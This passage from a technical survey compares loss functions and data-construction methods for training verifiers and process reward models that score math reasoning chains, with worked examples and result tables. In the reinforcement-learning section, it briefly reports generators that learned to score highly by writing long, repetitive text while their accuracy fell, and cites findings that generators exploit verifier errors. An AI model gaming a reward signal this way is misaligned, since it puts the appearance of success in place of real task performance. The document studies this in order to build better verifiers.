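Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the pairwise loss to a language model's own probabilities, so the model needs no separate output for the score. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used it to train verifiers for mathematics and programming. Their loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-))$, with

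$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $V$ is the verifier, and $G_{\text{SFT}}$ is the generator after finetuning on the original solutions. Yuan and colleagues split the same kind of log-ratio into a score for each step.

In each of V-STaR's three rounds of data collection, the current generator writes 16 solutions per problem, and a program checks them against an answer key or tests. Correct solutions join the generator's training data, and all solutions join the verifier's. The verifier then trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. If 20 of a problem's 48 solutions are correct, there are 560 possible pairs, but they contain no more information about correctness than the 48 labels.

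The paper reports gains of 4% to 17% in test accuracy over earlier methods with LLaMA2 models, but much of this could come from the repeated data collection. Hosseini and colleagues tested the loss more directly by training a DPO verifier and an ordinary ORM on the same solutions from a single round. On GSM8K, the ORM failed to make good use of more than four candidates, while the DPO verifier kept improving up to about 16. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the ORM did worse with more than 16 candidates. The paper shows these results only as curves.

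Even this experiment does not isolate the loss completely. The DPO verifier scores a solution by the probability of its whole text, while the ORM has a separate classification objective. Both were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. Cobbe and colleagues' ORM had kept improving up to 400 candidates, so the ORM's weakness here may be partly due to the training method.

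The loss trains the ratio $\hat r$, but Hosseini and colleagues rank solutions by $V(y \mid x)$ alone. Ranking by $V$ can give a different order from ranking by $\hat r$ because the omitted $G_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ varies between solutions.

DPO verifiers are language models, so they can also write solutions. In V-STaR, the verifier became worse at writing solutions after a few training updates, even as it became much better at selecting them. The DPO loss rewards only an increase in the probability of correct solutions relative to incorrect ones, which can happen even if both become less probable.

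The energy outcome reward model (EORM), which Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, introduced, is a small separate network that reads a chain and outputs one number. They call this number the energy $E$, and a lower energy means a better chain, so $-E$ plays the role of the raw score. For one question, the loss averages over every pair of a correct and an incorrect chain:

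$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}_+||\mathcal{Y}_-|}\sum_{y_+}\sum_{y_-}\log\big(1+e^{E(y_+)-E(y_-)}\big)$$

The term "energy" comes from physics, where a state's probability is proportional to $e^{-E}$. Turning energies into probabilities would require a sum over all possible chains, but that sum is the same for every candidate, so the program can skip it and choose the candidate with the lowest energy.

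Jiang and colleagues trained EORM on 256 chains per problem from each of five generators. When it chose among 256 chains from Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 90.7% on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH, compared with 76.6% and 28.9% for the base model alone. These figures show that a small ranker can be useful, but they don't measure its gain over cross-entropy. The main comparisons are with the base models and with specially finetuned generators, so they mix the benefit of the loss with that of having 256 attempts.

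### Ordering the steps within a chain

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, apply a contrastive loss to the steps of a single chain. They define the value $Q$ of a step as the log-odds that an ideal generator would reach the right answer from that step. They assume that this generator usually follows a correct step with another correct one, and that it succeeds more often from a correct prefix than from an incorrect one.

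The value should then rise with each correct step. Before a step is written, the chance of success is an average over the cases in which the step turns out right or wrong. Once the step is there and is right, only the better case remains. By the same reasoning, the value falls with each further wrong step, because a chance to recover has passed. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the correct steps and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the wrong ones, the order is

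$$\cdots < Q_{w_2} < Q_{w_1} \ll Q_0 < Q_{c_1} < Q_{c_2} < \cdots$$

where $Q_0$ is the value before the first step. The loss that Li and Li use in practice leaves out the order among the wrong steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

$C$ and $W$ are the sets of correct and wrong steps, and $c_0$ is the start, whose value is fixed at 0. Each term is a listwise softmax loss that compares a correct step with the earlier correct steps and all the wrong ones. The margin $\zeta$ is added to the wrong steps' scores, so the loss becomes small only when those scores are much lower than the correct step's.

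In chain C of the pencil problem, only step 1 is correct. If the three steps score 1, −3 and −4, the loss is 0.40 with no margin and 0.85 with $\zeta = 2$.

Li and Li trained verifiers with this loss and with cross-entropy on the Math-Shepherd data. They ranked each chain by its lowest step score and chose among 128 chains per problem. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school problems.

| Test | Generator | Cross-entropy | Ranking, $\zeta = 2$ | Ranking, $\zeta = 4$ |
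|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MATH-500 | MuggleMath-13B | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |
| GSM-Plus | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| GSM-Plus | MuggleMath-13B | 62.2% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| GSM-Plus | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 70.8% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

The paper's headline gain is 11.6 points, from 39.8% with the cross-entropy verifier to 51.4% with the ranking verifier. This gain is much larger than the others, partly because the cross-entropy verifier got worse with more candidates. With eight chains from the same generator, the cross-entropy verifier reached 43.6% and the ranking verifier 47.6%. With $\zeta = 4$, the ranking verifier scored higher in every comparison in the table, usually by 1 to 4 points. With $\zeta = 2$, it scored lower in two of the six.

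The margin seems to matter at least as much as the ranking. On a slightly smaller training set, removing the margin lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% for the three generators in the order of the table. The first two are well below the accuracies with cross-entropy. The theory also suggests ranking the wrong steps among themselves, but this made the verifier worse with most margins. Li and Li attribute this to noisy labels, since every step after the first error is automatically marked wrong.

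One of the paper's examples shows the difference between a good ranking and a usable threshold. A seven-step solution makes a sign error at step 4. The cross-entropy verifier's scores fall gradually, from 0.848 at step 3 to 0.628 at step 4, so a cutoff of 0.5 would miss the error. The ranking verifier's scores, converted by $\sigma$, mark the error clearly by dropping from 0.482 to 0.004. But the three correct steps before the error score between 0.424 and 0.487, so the same cutoff would reject them too.

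Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that shifting all the step values in a chain leaves their order unchanged, so values from different chains aren't on a common scale. Such a shift can still change the loss, because the start is fixed at 0 and the other steps move relative to it. But that 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of success for every question, however easy or hard, so the values can express progress from the start but not the chance of success itself.

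### Step scores as conditional probabilities

Conditional reward modelling, the method that Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose instead, gives the product of step scores a definite meaning. For each step $t$, the verifier estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the chain first goes wrong at that step, given that it has not gone wrong before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a chain of $T$ steps never goes wrong is

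$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

The method treats this as the probability that the final answer is correct. A chain with the right answer has the loss $-\log S(T)$. A chain with a wrong answer, whose first error is at step $z$, has the loss

$$-\log\big(1-S(T)\big) \;-\; \log\Big[h(z)\prod_{t=1}^{z-1}\big(1-h(t)\big)\Big]$$

The first part of the loss penalizes the verifier for giving low probability to an error anywhere in the chain, and the second for giving low probability to the first error's actual position. Suppose the verifier assigns $h = 0.1$, 0.6 and 0.2 to the steps of chain C. Then $S(T) = 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.288$. The first error is at step 2, so the first part is $-\log(1 - 0.288) = 0.34$ and the second is $-\log(0.6 \times 0.9) = 0.62$.

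Although it is meant to link the steps, this loss is pointwise because it never compares one chain with another. For a chain with the right answer, it equals the sum of ordinary cross-entropy losses for steps labelled correct. For a chain with a wrong answer, the second part is the sum of cross-entropy losses up to the first error, and later steps are ignored. Lightman and colleagues' PRM was already similar, since their labellers stopped at the first mistake and the team multiplied the step probabilities. This loss adds a term for the outcome of the whole chain.

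Zhang, Shan and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the Math-Shepherd data with the same base models. The results below are for choosing among 128 chains from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Verifier's base model | Cross-entropy | Q-value ranking | Conditional reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.7% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 54.6% | 55.8% | 56.6% |
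| GSM-Plus | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.6% |

Conditional reward modelling gained 2 to 3 points over cross-entropy in three of the four rows and lost 0.4 in the other. It ranked chains by the product of their step scores, whereas the other methods used the lowest step score, so part of the gain may come from the ranking method rather than the loss.

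The location of the first error was essential because the final answer alone cannot show which factor in the product should be low. With the Qwen base model on MATH-500, removing the part of the loss that uses this location lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% for majority voting. Using that part for only 10% of the available data brought accuracy back up to 47.6%.

Conditional reward modelling had a larger advantage when a verifier's scores were used to train a generator by reinforcement learning without an answer key. The resulting generator solved 77.8% of MATH-500, against 71.6% with a cross-entropy verifier and 72.0% with Q-value ranking. With those two verifiers, the generators learned to score highly by writing long, repetitive text while their accuracy fell. Conditional reward modelling rewards each step with $\log(1-h(t))$, which is never positive, so extra steps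 cannot raise the total. This does not fully explain the advantage, because taking logarithms of the other verifiers' scores led the generators to write extremely short answers instead, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Where pointwise training does as well

The retrained verifiers provide the best evidence on whether Q-value ranking improves on cross-entropy in general. Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared them on two benchmarks, with two base models and five candidate counts from 8 to 128. Q-value ranking did better in 10 of the 20 comparisons and cross-entropy in 9, with one tie. On GSM-Plus, cross-entropy did better in all five comparisons with the Llama base model, and Q-value ranking did better in all five with the Qwen base model. The benefit that Li and Li found therefore depends on the verifier's base model and the generator, so a developer cannot assume it for a new system.

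A contrastive loss also does not make up for a shortage of data. When Li and Li trained on half of their data, both losses gave about 20% accuracy on MATH-500 with chains from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, below the 24.4% expected from choosing a chain at random.

The two kinds of loss may also fail in different ways when the labels are poor. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on single labels encourages a verifier to fit surface patterns and that training on pairs reduces this tendency, but they do not compare the two losses. Training on pairs removes clues that both chains share, such as the topic of the question, but not clues that differ between them, such as a more confident style in the correct chains.

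The strongest reason to prefer a pointwise loss is calibration. A verifier is calibrated if, among the chains to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are correct. Cross-entropy favours calibration because it is lowest when the scores match the true probabilities. Calibrated scores make a fixed threshold meaningful. They also let a system compare answers to different questions, or decline to answer when even the best chain is probably wrong. Cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration in practice, because a verifier can overfit or be applied to questions and generators unlike those in its training data.

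Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested how well each loss compares chains from different questions by ranking the chains for all questions together. They measured how strongly the correct chains were concentrated near the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cross-entropy scored 0.845 on GSM-Plus and 0.781 on MATH-500, Q-value ranking 0.799 and 0.776, and conditional reward modelling 0.850 and 0.801. The two pointwise losses, cross-entropy and conditional reward modelling, beat Q-value ranking on both datasets, though cross-entropy led by only 0.005 on MATH-500. The test measures order rather than calibration, since a verifier whose probabilities were all too high could still rank the chains perfectly.

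## Building pairs of correct and incorrect steps

A contrastive loss trains a verifier to use whatever differences separate correct from incorrect steps in its training pairs, whether in reasoning or only in topic, length or style. The incorrect steps, called negatives, therefore largely determine what the verifier learns.

Suppose the prefix is the pencil problem with the step "3 × 8 = 24 pencils at the start", and the correct next step is "24 ÷ 2 = 12 remain". A developer could pair that step with several kinds of negative:

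| Source of the negative | Example | What it takes to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Another problem | "The train travels 180 km" | Noticing that it is not about pencils |
| A corrupted copy of the correct step | "24 ÷ 2 = 13 remain" | Checking one division |
| A mistake by the generator | "Before the sale the shop has 24 + 4 = 28" | Understanding the order of events in the question |

A verifier whose only incorrect examples are steps from other problems and corrupted copies of correct steps can reach a low loss without learning to follow the question. Khalifa and colleagues found that creating incorrect steps by editing reference steps did not help. The edited steps were recognizable as edits and did not resemble the mistakes language models make.

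Chi and Wang (2026) build artificial errors more carefully in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They start from a logical derivation that a program has verified, corrupt one step, and recompute the later steps to follow from the error. They then turn both versions into prose with the same names and background, so the two differ mainly in their reasoning. Training a verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B on this data raised its average best-of-8 score on seven logic benchmarks from 0.528 to 0.591. On the mathematical chains of ProcessBench, its average rose from 4.1 to only 19.2, so errors built from logic templates seem to prepare a verifier poorly for mistakes in mathematics.

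For tests of AI agents, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes making negative examples from highly rated records of an agent's work. Small edits to the agent's text introduce a fault but leave the recorded tool calls unchanged, so length and formatting do not reveal the fault.

### Aligning wrong solutions with a reference

GRACE, the 2023 system in which a verifier steers a generator step by step, uses the generator's own mistakes as negative examples. For each training question, Khalifa and colleagues sampled several solutions and kept only those with a wrong final answer, since each must contain a mistake. They collected roughly 100,000 per task. A program then located the mistakes by comparing each solution with a reference solution.

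Comparing the steps in order fails if one solution skips or adds a step. The program therefore uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a method from biology for aligning sequences of different lengths. The algorithm is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building on the answers to smaller versions of it. Let $L_{i,j}$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ sampled steps with the first $j$ reference steps. Then

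$$L_{i,j} = \min\big\{\,L_{i-1,j-1} + 1 - P_{i,j},\;\; L_{i-1,j} + c,\;\; L_{i,j-1} + c\,\big\}$$

Here $P_{i,j}$ is the similarity of the two steps, which a language model computes from their wording, and $c$ is the penalty for leaving a step unpaired. If the similarity is above a threshold, there is no penalty for pairing the steps.

For example, let the sound chain A be the reference and chain C, which puts the delivery before the sale, be the sampled solution. Suppose that $c = 0.5$. The first steps are identical, so pairing them is free. C's third step, "28 ÷ 2 = 14 remain", is worded almost like A's second, "24 ÷ 2 = 12 remain", so that pair is free too. Suppose that pairing C's second step with A's second costs 0.7, pairing it with A's third costs 0.3, and pairing the two third steps costs 0.6. The program fills in this table from the top left:

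| | No reference steps | A1: 3 × 8 = 24 | A2: 24 ÷ 2 = 12 | A3: 12 + 4 = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampled steps | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C1: 3 × 8 = 24 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C2: 24 + 4 = 28 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C3: 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bottom right cell contains the lowest total cost, 1.0. Tracing the program's path back from that cell gives the alignment, which pairs C1 with A1 and C3 with A2 and leaves C2 and A3 unpaired. Pairing the steps in order would have given a total cost of 1.3.

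The program then works through the alignment from the start and handles three cases:

- **Comparable steps** have a partner. The program compares the numbers after their equals signs. If the numbers match, the sampled step joins the prefix. If they differ, the reference step and the sampled step become a training pair, and the program stops.
- **An extra step** appears only in the sampled solution. The program treats it as incorrect and pairs it with the next reference step.
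- **A missing step** appears only in the reference. The program adds it to the prefix.

Stopping at the first mismatch keeps errors out of the prefix. In the example, C1 matches A1 and joins the prefix. C2 is extra, so the program pairs it with A2. C3 gives 14 where A2 gives 12, so the program pairs them too and stops.

Both pairs have the prefix "3 × 8 = 24" and the correct step "24 ÷ 2 = 12 remain". The negative "28 ÷ 2 = 14 remain" shows a weakness of the method, since a verifier could reject it just because 28 is not in the prefix. The number is missing because the program left out the extra step.

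The program can also mark a valid step as incorrect. Suppose a sampled solution begins like chain B, with "8 ÷ 2 = 4 pencils for each box", and goes wrong later. The program either treats this first step as extra or compares its 4 with the reference's 24, and labels it incorrect in both cases.

Every correct step in a pair comes from the reference and every incorrect one from the generator, so a verifier could also learn to recognise a step's source rather than its correctness. Finetuning the generator on reference solutions reduces the difference in style between the two sources. The verifier must also have learned more than to tell them apart, because it improves the choice among candidates during decoding, when all of them come from the generator.

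The verifier has about 340 million parameters, outputs scores between −1 and 1, and is trained using a max-margin loss with a margin of 1. For GSM8K, the finetuned generator proposes 20 candidates for each step, and the verifier's score is weighted by $\beta = 0.7$ when choosing among them. Accuracy fell when $\beta$ was too high, so the generator's probabilities remained useful.

### GRACE's results and the failure of cross-entropy

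The table shows final-answer accuracy on GSM8K. The solution verifier is an ORM. Both it and majority voting used 40 chains with FLAN-T5-Large and 20 with LLaMA-7B.

| Method | FLAN-T5-Large | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9% | 12.9% |
| Solution verifier | 20.5% | 9.6% |
| Majority voting | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| GRACE | 34.3% | 16.2% |
| GRACE with majority voting | 36.3% | 30.9% |

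A single GRACE chain beat majority voting with one generator and lost to it with the other. Voting over several GRACE chains did best with both generators.

The solution verifier did worse than using no verifier. Khalifa and colleagues suspected that chains with right answers but faulty reasoning had spoiled its training data. When they used only reference solutions as correct examples, the verifier improved but still did worse than majority voting, so these chains explain only part of the problem.

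GRACE also seems to improve the reasoning in chains that reach the right answer. On 200 questions that GRACE and greedy decoding both answered correctly, annotators found major mistakes in 18 of the greedy solutions and 10 of GRACE's, so trace error fell from 9.0% to 5.0%. A difference of eight solutions could be partly due to chance. With GPT-3.5 as the judge on about 300 questions, the drop was smaller, from 7.0% to 5.2%.

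The choice of loss made a much larger difference. On GSM8K development questions, GRACE reached 38.2% with the max-margin loss and 37.6% with the pairwise logistic loss, both of which are contrastive, but only 16.8% with binary cross-entropy. A verifier that gave every step the same score would have left the choice to the generator's probabilities, and choosing by those alone gave 27.5% on the test questions. The cross-entropy verifier therefore seems to have made the choice of steps worse.

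Khalifa and colleagues cite this result as evidence for contrastive training but do not explain why the gap is so large. One flaw in the comparison is that their decoding formula treats the verifier's score as a log probability, while the cross-entropy verifier supplied the probability itself. For steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this shrinks the difference between their scores from 2.2 to 0.8. That would weaken the verifier's influence, but it cannot explain why the verifier did harm.

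The way GRACE uses the scores probably matters more. It picks one of 20 candidates at every step and cannot go back, so one overrated step can ruin the chain. Contrastive training compares steps that follow the same prefix, as GRACE must do when decoding. Lightman and colleagues instead used their successful pointwise PRM to rank finished chains. Li and Li's cross-entropy verifiers also ranked finished chains, and they were usually only a few points behind the contrastive ones. The 21-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a contrastive loss will help elsewhere.

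GRACE also needs a reference solution for every training question. A GRACE verifier trained on GSM8K did 7 to 8% worse on two simpler arithmetic sets than verifiers trained on those sets, but it still beat greedy decoding.

### Mostly correct steps in mostly incorrect chains

PRM800K provides human step labels, but they are unbalanced. Labellers marked 73.1% of its steps as correct, while only 14.2% of its chains end in a correct solution. The share of correct chains is low largely because Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose convincing wrong answers for labelling. In a small first phase, before they began selecting this way, 85.1% of the chains were correct.

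Most of the steps are labelled correct because labellers stopped at the first mistake. A chain whose first error is at step five contributes four correct labels and one incorrect one. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that about 76% of the steps are labelled correct, 12% neutral and 12% incorrect.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that this imbalance, combined with cross-entropy, leads verifiers to overrate plausible but incorrect steps. Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a verifier that Alibaba's researchers trained on labels from rollouts and a model judge. The verifier accepts 69.3% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps. It was not trained on PRM800K, so that dataset cannot be the direct cause, but the verifier's own training data may be similarly unbalanced.

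In theory, imbalance alone should make a verifier more lenient without changing how it ranks steps. If a share $\pi$ of the training steps is correct, the ideal raw score for a step $x$ under cross-entropy is

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{correct})}{p(x \mid \text{incorrect})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.731$, the second term adds 1.0 to every score, so a step with evenly balanced evidence gets a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.5. The order of the steps stays the same, and raising the acceptance threshold from 0.5 to 0.73 would cancel the effect. A real verifier may also learn less about errors because its training data contains fewer of them, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

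Developers can also rebalance the training data. *TIM-PRM* (2025) describes giving extra weight to chains that contain an error, so that the verifier does not learn to answer "correct" every time. Wang and colleagues repeated such chains during training, but this raised best-of-8 accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.2%. Both verifiers judge reasoning about images as well as text.

### How PRISM builds and orders its pairs

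Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a method that trains an existing PRM further with the pairwise logistic loss. Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect next step for the same prefix. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. Most of them probably come from its small first phase, the only one in which labellers judged alternative steps for the same prefix.

To get more pairs, PRISM reuses later steps from the same chain as negatives. After the prefix "3 × 8 = 24" in chain A, the correct next step is "24 ÷ 2 = 12 remain", and the negative could be "12 + 4 = 16". That step is true and belongs in the solution, but the prefix has not yet established that 12 pencils remain. Reusing steps brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. The researchers reason that because these negatives are relevant to the problem and free of the artefacts that editing leaves, the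 verifier must judge whether a step follows from the prefix.

Using later steps as negatives can mislabel them, because some are also valid next steps. If a problem asks for the total price of some pens and some books, a solution can calculate either price first. If a chain starts with the pens, the resulting pair labels the correct calculation for the books as incorrect. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how many of their negatives are valid next steps.

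Even when the labels are correct, a verifier may learn only to reject steps that use numbers the prefix has not yet introduced, without checking any reasoning. About 88% of the 220,000 pairs have a later step as the negative, and many later steps use such numbers.

PRISM then orders the pairs by difficulty. The difficulty of a pair is the verifier's score for the correct step minus its score for the incorrect one. Training starts with pairs that the verifier separates widely and moves on to closer ones:

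| Round | Gap between the two scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 23,500 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 23,500 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10,000 |

PRISM discards every pair in which the incorrect step scores higher, on the grounds that such pairs are too hard to learn from reliably. But these pairs contain the clearest examples of the fault PRISM is meant to correct, which is that some incorrect steps get undeservedly high scores. Only 12,000 of the 26,000 pairs built directly from PRM800K remain after filtering. The verifier already separates more than half of the 132,000 pairs in the full set by at least 0.5.

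If the 132,000 pairs include those 12,000, PRISM keeps about 62% of the pairs with later steps but only 46% of the others. In that case, the existing verifier would reject the later steps more easily than the mistakes that people labelled, although the paper presents the later steps as hard negatives.

Discarding pairs probably removes some wrong labels, because the verifier may well score a later step highly when it is a valid next step. Agrawal and colleagues compared training with and without the curriculum only on the pairs they kept, so the effect of discarding the others is unknown.

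### The contributions of loss and data

PRISM lowered the false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate, the share of correct steps rejected, rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The versions in between show where the change came from:

| Further training of the Qwen verifier | False positives | False negatives | Overall PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
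| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, curriculum (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

With the small set of pairs, the pairwise loss lowered the false-positive rate by about 8 points. Adding the later-step negatives lowered it by a further 13 points, the largest single change. The same large set had little effect with cross-entropy, so the added data helped only with the pairwise loss. The curriculum contributed about half a point.

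The overall score rose by 1.8 points with the 12,000 pairs and the curriculum. It rose by only 0.7 points more with the later-step negatives, even though these negatives produced most of the fall in false positives.

### Better ranking or a stricter verifier

A verifier can lower its false-positive rate simply by rejecting more steps, correct and incorrect alike. The pairwise loss makes this hard to rule out because it lets the overall level of the scores drift during training.

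A rough calculation can separate strictness from ranking ability. Suppose that the raw scores of correct and incorrect steps follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FNR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ alone. The original verifier has $d' = 1.72 - 0.51 = 1.21$, and PRISM has $1.14 + 0.07 = 1.21$. On this model, the original verifier with a stricter threshold would have had nearly the same two error rates as PRISM.

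Training with cross-entropy on the 132,000 pairs gives a $d'$ of 1.11. The pairwise loss therefore seems better than cross-entropy for this data, though it hardly improves on the starting point.

The calculation depends on the shape of the two curves, and real scores may not follow bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the threshold, and report that PRISM's trade-off was better than the original verifier's. This is more direct evidence that ranking improved somewhat. The fall from 69.3% to 47.1% still overstates the improvement, because the two verifiers reject very different shares of correct steps.

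Results on ProcessBench also suggest that much of the change is in how strict the verifier is. The table compares the original verifier with PRISM after its third round of training.

| ProcessBench set | Faulty chains with the error located | Sound chains accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% → 73.4% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 77.2 → 77.0 |
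| OlympiadBench | 54.6% → 58.5% | 85.5% → 72.6% | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8% → 57.8% | 83.4% → 72.6% | 66.1 → 64.8 |

PRISM found more errors in every set, but it also rejected many more sound chains, especially on the olympiad-level problems. The combined score improved only on GSM8K.

The paper also gives a proof that pairwise training lowers the false-positive rate at any given false-negative rate. The proof assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of incorrect ones by the same amount. PRISM's false negatives nearly tripled, so the scores of many correct steps must have fallen, which contradicts that assumption.

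### Using PRISM to select chains and train a generator

Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-N selection and up to 22% when guiding a step-by-step search. The gains appeared in both mathematics and programming. The verifier was a Qwen model, and the gains were especially large when the chains came from a Llama model instead of another Qwen model. These gains are better evidence of improved ranking than the false-positive rate, but strictness also affects them. The researchers summed the verifier's scores for all chains with the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total. A stricter verifier changes these totals even if it ranks the chains in the same order. The MATH-500 tests also used only 100 problems.

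Using the verifier's scores to train a generator gave mixed results. A Qwen2.5-1.5B generator trained with PRISM reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original verifier. It also did better with PRISM on MATH-500 (15.8% vs. 14.2%) and on a set of AMC competition problems (9.6% vs. 3.6%). It did slightly worse on two harder sets, Minerva (5.9% vs. 6.3%) and Olympiad (4.0% vs. 5.0%), and solved none of the AIME problems with either verifier. The paper does not report the generator's accuracy before training, so it is unclear whether training with either verifier helped.

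PRISM is based on the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives, which the researchers support with a theorem about best-of-N. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 reinforcement learning studies, reports that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can find an error and reproduce it. False positives that a generator can exploit halt its progress or make its performance collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Lowering the false-positive rate therefore helps most if it removes the errors that a generator would learn to exploit.

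### Training a model to write harder errors

PRISM discards the pairs that its verifier ranks wrongly. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) instead seek such errors by training a second language model to rewrite correct steps as incorrect ones that the verifier will accept. This model earns 1 point for an incorrect step that the verifier accepts, 0 for one that it rejects, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier earns 1 point for each right judgement and loses 1 for each wrong one. A program decides whether a step is correct by comparing it with the reference solution.

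As the verifier improves, the errors have to become subtler. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, depending on whether the result is odd or even. Early in training, the model miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly calculated the chance of rolling a 2 in each case but averaged the two chances equally, which gives 1/4. Weighting them by how likely each case is gives the correct answer, 2/9.

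Half of the verifier's training steps are reference steps, and the rest are errors written by the current and earlier versions of the other model, so that the verifier doesn't forget easier errors. In tests with four generators on five mathematics benchmarks, the researchers report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier trained verifier, but a plain average of the paper's individual results gives 2.3 points. Using a larger model to write the errors helped more than using a larger verifier.

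The verifier still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold. One used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the model writing the errors rarely made this kind of mistake, so the verifier had little chance to learn to catch it.

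## Verifiers that write out their checking

Most verifiers described so far read a chain once and output a number, so they cannot redo a calculation or test a claim on an example before scoring. A generative verifier gives its verdict as text, so it can write out a check first. Written checks catch subtle errors that a single reading misses, but they take far more computation, and the verdict can be correct even when the check is faulty.

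### From a classification score to the word "Yes"

A discriminative verifier, the usual kind, outputs only a score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, replaced this score with a question in words. Their verifier reads a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

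$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Training teaches the model to predict "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. The loss for a correct solution is $-\log p_\theta(\text{Yes})$, which has the same form as cross-entropy, so this change alone should make little difference. In the researchers' tests, the new verifier did about as well as a discriminative one or slightly better.

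The larger gain came from letting the verifier write a check $v$ before answering. Sampling gives a different check each time, so the researchers averaged the score over $K$ checks, usually 32:

$$r_K(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)}, I\big)$$

Suppose the verifier checks chain D from the pencil problem three times. In two checks, it identifies the error (half of 24 is 12, not 8) and assigns "Yes" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. In the third, it checks only the final answer and assigns 0.95. The average is 0.34, so D still ranks below a sound chain with a score near 1.

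### Training on synthetic checks

Training such a verifier requires examples of written checks. For GSM8K, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per training problem from Gemini 1.0 Pro and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones. The same model then wrote several checks of each solution. Keeping every check with the right verdict gave poor data, because a model that guesses is right half the time. So they showed the model another solution with the correct answer while it wrote the checks. The trained verifier works without this reference solution.

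They then discarded checks whose verdicts disagreed with the answer key, and dropped a solution entirely unless more than half of its checks agreed with the key. This rule can remove a chain like D, which the key marks as correct despite its error, but only if at least half of its checks identify the error. Otherwise, the filter keeps the checks that approve D and discards the ones that identify the error.

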